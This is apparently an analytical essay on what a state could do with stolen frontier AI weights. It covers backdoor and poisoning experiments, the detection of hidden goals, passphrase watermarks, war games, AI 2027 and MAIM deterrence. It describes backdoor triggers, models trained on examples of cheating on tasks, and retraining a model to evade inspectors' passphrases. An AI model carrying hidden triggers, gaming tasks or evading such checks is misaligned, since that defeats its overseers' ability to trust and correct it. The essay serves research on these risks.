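| Misreads a handwritten digit as 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The 19th-century style came from training on bird names that are no longer in use, and the harmful answers from training on examples of a model cheating on simple tasks. That experiment always used 970 examples, and the effect was strongest when a fifth of them were poisoned.

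Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the task and the name Michael always appear together in the poisoned lists, so either could be the cue for German, and the model tends to learn the task as the cue. The clean lists show the same task without Michael or German, which leaves the name as the better cue. Two further checks support this explanation. The effect vanished when the researchers removed the name from the poisoned lists, and longer training on the poisoned data alone did not produce it, except in Gemma, which learned the behaviour from 100,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones.

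The experiments do not show that a captor would strengthen a backdoor by fine-tuning a stolen model on clean data. Clarke and colleagues mixed both kinds of data in a single training run, whereas a captor would add its data after the owner had finished training. Their models were also tiny compared with a frontier model. The danger would be clearest if the captor used one copy of the stolen model to write training examples for another. The two copies would share the starting weights that this kind of transfer requires. The German habit passed through lists of numbers, which no censor would have stopped.

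### Finding a backdoor, and using one to trace a theft

To find a backdoor, a captor would have to look for signs of it in the weights or in the model's internal activity, because there are too many possible triggers to try them all. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ possibilities, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 300 million years.

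Searching a model for hidden behaviour sometimes works. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that they could use simple measurements of internal activity to detect, with high accuracy, when models like those in Hubinger's experiment were about to misbehave. But they had planted the backdoors themselves and knew what kind of behaviour to expect. In another Anthropic experiment, in 2025, four teams looked for a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. A captor would have more access than the fourth team but less than the other three, because it would have the weights without the training data.

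In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers can detect. For some simple kinds of model, they proved that even inspecting the weights would not help. They did not prove this for large language models, but nobody has a method that can guarantee such a model is free of backdoors. Whoever stole a model could look for known kinds of backdoor but would have to accept some risk from other kinds.

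Banerjee suggests planting a secret passphrase in a model so that it can be traced if stolen. Planting several would make this more reliable. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the expected reply to one phrase, its chance of matching five independent phrases would be 1 in 10¹⁵. Fine-tuning would not necessarily remove such marks. Jiashu Xu and colleagues reported in 2024 that those they planted in 11 language models survived it.

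A closed network would prevent this kind of tracing, but the captor could still trigger a harmful backdoor through its own inputs, such as a date, the name of one of its weapons or an order in its military's standard format.

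## War games, forecasts and arguments about a stolen frontier model

A government that stole a frontier model would have to decide how to use it, knowing that the weights might contain a backdoor and that using them might expose the theft. No public record shows a government making that decision, so the evidence comes from war games, written scenarios and strategic arguments.

In a war game, people play governments or companies and respond to a prepared crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one such exercise at RAND. Players advising the American president first learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) within 12 months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. Players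 who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive measures. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Girven, writing about the RAND exercises, presents them as evidence of how people reason rather than as predictions of what a government would do.

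Games about China are weaker when Americans play the Chinese side. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated conflict over Taiwan and acknowledges that the game's all-American China team may have projected American thinking onto Beijing. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an exercise the center ran with members of Congress in July 2026, in which an AI agent played Beijing. Nobody knows whether such an agent behaves more like the Chinese leadership than an American player would.

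The designers' instructions can also determine a war game's result. In an experiment described on the defence website War on the Rocks, AI models playing rival states kept finding ways to avoid nuclear war. Then the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons. A team told to win the AI race would presumably steal a model more readily than a team told to protect its country's trade.

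These exercises dealt with a rival's own AI programme, a war or a nuclear crisis, not with a stolen model. A scenario works out one sequence of events in detail, while a strategic argument starts from what states are assumed to want and derives what they should do. Both can expose a weak assumption but, like war games, they are not evidence of what a particular state would do.

### The captor's options

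Banerjee's list of motives for stealing weights is a useful starting point, although it covers activists as well as states. The table adds the options the list leaves out, and its ratings are judgements.

| Option | Main benefit | Main cost or limit | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in the captor's own AI research | Faster progress towards its next model | Chips, which experiments also need | Low |
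| Intelligence and military work | Hacking, analysis, planning | Chips, and possible backdoors | Rises with the number of users |
| Study for weaknesses | Ways to mislead the owner's systems | A few skilled researchers | Very low |
| Sharing with allies or domestic firms | Favours, and more engineers | Loss of control over copies | High |
| Sale | Money | Few buyers, and a price that soon falls | High |
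| Public release | Damage to the owner's business | Gives up exclusive use | Almost certain |
| Deletion | Avoids a dispute with the owner | Gives up all the benefits | None from use |

A state has little financial reason to steal a frontier model. Banerjee argues that a country such as Russia could not sell access to a stolen model as cheaply as OpenAI, because it has fewer chips and could not spread its costs over as many customers. If the owner had not yet released the model, it could do so and win the customers back. Another state might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. The most likely buyers would be countries with serious AI programmes, which are also the most able to steal the model themselves.

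A state that wanted to hurt the owner more than it wanted to use the stolen model might release it publicly. Doing so would also take control away from other governments. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in an AI crisis and lost leverage because of a rival open-weight model. A state that released a stolen model would likewise lose leverage over anyone who downloaded it.

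Banerjee's list omits studying a stolen model to learn how to defeat it, although this is the best-documented use of captured aircraft. If the owner's armed forces used the model to sort intelligence or identify targets, the captor could use a few servers to search for inputs that caused errors, testing as many as it liked without the owner seeing. The owner might retrain the model, but related models often share weaknesses. This option seems underrated, given how little it costs and how easily a government could hide it.

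The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* expects China to use stolen models for military purposes and to find unknown software weaknesses. A victim would see the attack but might not identify the model behind it. In Rodriguez and Harris's 2024 podcast episode, Sella Nevo said that a model able to do something terrible would remain dangerous after better ones appeared. He also thought that theft might give a country years of advantage in the wider competition. That estimate now looks too high for China, whose models trail the leading ones by months, but it could still be right for a particular weapons programme.

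Banerjee sees the most value in a model that its developer uses internally but has not released, provided it speeds up AI research. A thief could use such a model inside one closed laboratory, where few people would need to know about it. Speeding up AI research has become a more realistic motive for theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies whose models a thief would want.

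### When secret use is better than wide use

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a captor is *g* = 6 months behind the owner. It steals a model that makes its AI research *s* = 1.5 times as fast as its own best model does. It would have built an equally good model in six months anyway, so the theft speeds up six months of work and yields

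*g* × (*s* − 1) = 6 × 0.5 = 3 months of extra progress.

Wider use brings a further benefit *b*, expressed as the number of months of research progress that the government would value equally. It also raises the probability *p* that the owner finds out. Discovery costs the captor *L* months through retaliation, lost access to chips and tighter security against its next theft. The theft itself costs *c* = 1 month, because the agents and hackers could have worked on something else. The net value is

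*g*(*s* − 1) + *b* − *pL* − *c*

| Use of the stolen model | *b* | *p* | Net value if discovery costs 8 months | Net value if discovery costs 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research only | 0 | 10% | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Research and intelligence agencies | 0.5 | 20% | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Research, intelligence and armed forces | 1.5 | 50% | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| All of these and a public service | 2 | 100% | −4.0 | +1.0 |

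The captor does best by keeping the model in the laboratory if discovery would be a large setback, and by giving it to the armed forces as well if the setback would be small. A public service is a mistake in either case. As with acting on Enigma decrypts, the extra benefit of wider use has to exceed the extra risk of discovery multiplied by the setback it would cause. Here, extending the model from research to the armed forces adds 1.5 months of benefit and 40 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if discovery would set the captor back by less than 3.75 months.

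The theft may not be worthwhile. With an eight-month penalty, even secret research use has to gain the captor more than 1.8 months to make up for the risk and the resources the operation uses. A model that speeds up research by only 10 per cent gains 0.6 months. A captor three months behind gains 1.5 months from the original model, which is also too little.

The result changes again if the owner detects the theft as it happens. The captor then faces the penalty whatever it does, so it would steal the model only if it expected a mild response. Once caught, though, it gains much less from secrecy and has more reason to use the model widely. To discourage this, the owner would have to hold back some of its retaliation and threaten to carry it out if the model spread.

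The formula overstates the gain for countries that are far behind. It predicts a gain of 12 months for a state two years behind, but such a state would probably lack the researchers and chips to benefit and could download a similar model within about half a year. The speed-up *s* also depends on the captor's chips, so a model that greatly speeds up research in the owner's data centres might speed it up much less elsewhere. And a government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might accept almost any penalty to prevent it.

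### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known account of a government stealing a frontier model is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario based on trends, expert comments and about 25 tabletop war games. It offers a best guess at one possible future and compares itself to the American military's war games over Taiwan.

In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain leads a Chinese one called DeepCent by about six months. In mid-2026, Chinese leaders consider stealing OpenBrain's model Agent-1, which could make their research nearly 50 per cent faster. They think they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. If they wait, they might get a better model or find that they can no longer break in. Banerjee also suggests that thieves might get only one chance, but would not be surprised if they got many.

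They wait and steal the unreleased Agent-2 in February 2027. An OpenBrain monitoring system detects an unusual data transfer, and the company tells the White House. The government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan while DeepCent works to get Agent-2 running for its own research. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails. The algorithmic secrets it has already taken are of little use because it has no major AI project.

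The scenario's numbers show why waiting for Agent-2 might be worth the risk. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of all AI progress; the rest comes from more computing power. Tripling one half doubles the total pace, so a captor six months behind would gain six months under the formula above. Agent-1 would raise the total pace by only a quarter, for a gain of a month and a half. Both estimates are somewhat too high, because Chinese researchers would already have help from their own models.

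The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since compared it with events. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised that estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. The update also assessed several conditions that matter for the theft.

| Condition in the scenario for 2026 | The forecasters' judgement in mid-2026 |
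|---|---|
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Roughly right |
| China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power | Still a reasonable estimate |
| The Chinese government merges its AI companies' research | Apparently has not happened |
| OpenBrain's security can keep out criminal gangs | Probably not true of the real companies, though they may protect weights better than other systems |

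If the whole scenario were delayed in proportion, the theft would happen between about May and November 2027. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that during 2025 the scenario's forecasters pushed back their dates for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, then brought them forward again in early 2026.

None of this tests whether the theft would happen. A correct forecast of the gap between American and Chinese models makes the motive more plausible, but does not show that Chinese leaders would act on it. China also steals Agent-2 in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later AI Futures Project scenario, but this shows only that the organisation still finds the theft plausible.

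### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that feared a rival's AI project could try to sabotage it instead of stealing from it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect that if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI, rivals would sabotage it preventively, with measures such as cyberattacks or, in the worst case, strikes on data centres. States that expect this response should hold back. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

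Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, rejects the comparison because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, while a training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that will not. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines two assumptions that such a policy needs. One is that rivals can monitor progress towards a dangerous level of AI, and the other is that an attack at that point would prevent smarter-than-human systems. MIRI supports restraint as a goal, since it wants governments to stop the development of such systems.

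Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no great power would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an overwhelming advantage. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make the threats predictable. This is a good answer to people who think rejecting MAIM would prevent sabotage. But states would still have to recognise the dangerous moment, and one that expected to miss it might attack too early.

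Theft complicates the proposal because a government that can quietly steal a rival's model has a less dangerous alternative to bombing its data centre, and two countries with the same model have less reason to fear each other's lead. After a theft, destroying the owner's data centre would also no longer eliminate the model. Either side could still attack the other's chips, which are much harder to replace than a file. That kind of retaliation fails in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, but a better-prepared attack might succeed.

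### The owner's response

An owner that discovered a theft would first try to prevent another. Reaching level five on RAND's scale, which is meant to stop the most capable states, would be a drastic change for most AI companies. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), a government project at that level might need guarded buildings, computers with no outside connection, and checks on every supplier for hidden flaws. Two authorised people might have to approve each sensitive action, a rule the US National Security Agency adopted for some work after Edward Snowden's leaks. Vetting staff would be slow, and by one count nearly half of the leading AI researchers came from China. Nevo told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups working directly with the weights.

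According to Nevo, nobody has a reliable way to stop outsiders from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. A company could therefore protect its model best by keeping it away from customers, but it might respond to a theft by releasing the model sooner. Early release would recover some revenue and take away the captor's advantage over third countries. However, it would do little about a captor using the model secretly for research, and it could give criminals access to dangerous abilities before the safeguards were ready.

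Retaliation requires some confidence about who the thief was. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise about Chinese AGI in which players struggled to verify intelligence and choose a proportionate response. American agencies have so far responded to distillation by publicly naming companies, and in November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalties for illicit extraction. A theft of weights would probably bring a stronger reaction. Tighter limits on chips would best fit the offence, since they would restrict how much the thief could use the model.

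Sabotaging the captor's data centres would invite retaliation against the owner's. A 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, cited in War on the Rocks, found that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. The owner depends on its data centres at least as much as the captor does, so it should be wary of attacking first.

The two governments could also negotiate. Amodei (2026), in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials could use such a channel to raise a theft privately, and the government holding the stolen weights might offer to delete them in return for an end to retaliation.

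### Why deletion is hard to verify

Inspectors cannot count copies of a file the way they can weigh plutonium or count missiles. A compressed model with a trillion weights would fit on a pocket-sized disk. Even if inspectors watched the captor erase every disk in a data centre, the captor could still have a copy in a safe elsewhere. Encrypted data looks random, so an inspector who found a hidden copy might not recognise it.

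The captor could also keep much of the benefit even if it did delete the stolen model. It might already have trained its own models on the stolen model's answers, found weaknesses in the owner's systems or used the model to design better training methods. The parties to an agreement would have to decide whether the captor must delete those results too, and its engineers would still keep what they had learned.

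Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting large-scale use than of finding copies, because thousands of AI agents need many chips and a lot of power, which are harder to hide. If the captor let inspectors question the models running in its main data centres, they could try the owner's secret passphrases. But the captor would have to open some of its most sensitive buildings, and after each inspection it could train the model not to respond to the phrases they had used. A small research team with a few servers could still escape notice.

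An owner should therefore value a promise to delete the stolen model mainly as evidence of the captor's intentions. A verifiable limit on the captor's chips would be worth more, but the captor would presumably demand the same limit on the owner, which has more chips and so would give up more.

### Should fear of theft slow development or speed it up?

One response to the threat is to move faster, so that whatever a thief takes soon becomes obsolete. American officials and companies often make a related argument about China's own progress. In an essay about American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The House committee wants the United States to build a competitive alternative to China's cheap open-weight models. According to CSIS, Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a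 new global AI order in a July speech.

Developing new models quickly is less useful if a rival can steal those too. If the rival can take each one within two months of its completion, the lead in models is about two months however fast the owner works, and each advance strengthens both sides. Stolen weights do not come with the owner's chips or researchers, so Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* exaggerates when it says that companies that cannot secure their weights are "just building AGI for the CCP". But the risk of repeated theft is a strong reason to improve security before training a model that a rival would badly want.

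*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and the security of the weights. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A commenter wondered whether the company would have had a break between training runs anyway, which outsiders cannot easily check.

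Lifland (2026), who also worked on *AI 2027*, estimated a much smaller effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. That makes the delay easier to justify. In the invented example, a successful theft gives the captor three months. A delay that sets the owner back three days is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 3 percentage points. If the owner lost all six weeks, the delay would have to reduce that chance by about 46 points. Safety benefits would lower both thresholds.

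Amodei and Lifland disagree about going further. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants companies to slow down while the United States keeps its chip export controls and seeks agreement with China on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and supports the three bills Amodei backs, including one on chip security.

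Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes such a deal, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

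A country that slows down alone has to guard its models throughout the delay, because a rival that stole one could continue developing it. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic warned that the most dangerous model might be one "trained in secret" and given only to China's army and security service. A stolen model kept on closed networks would be just as hard to detect. Under a joint slowdown, a hidden copy would matter less if inspectors could account for most of the chips, because the country that stole it could run the model but would struggle to train a much better one.
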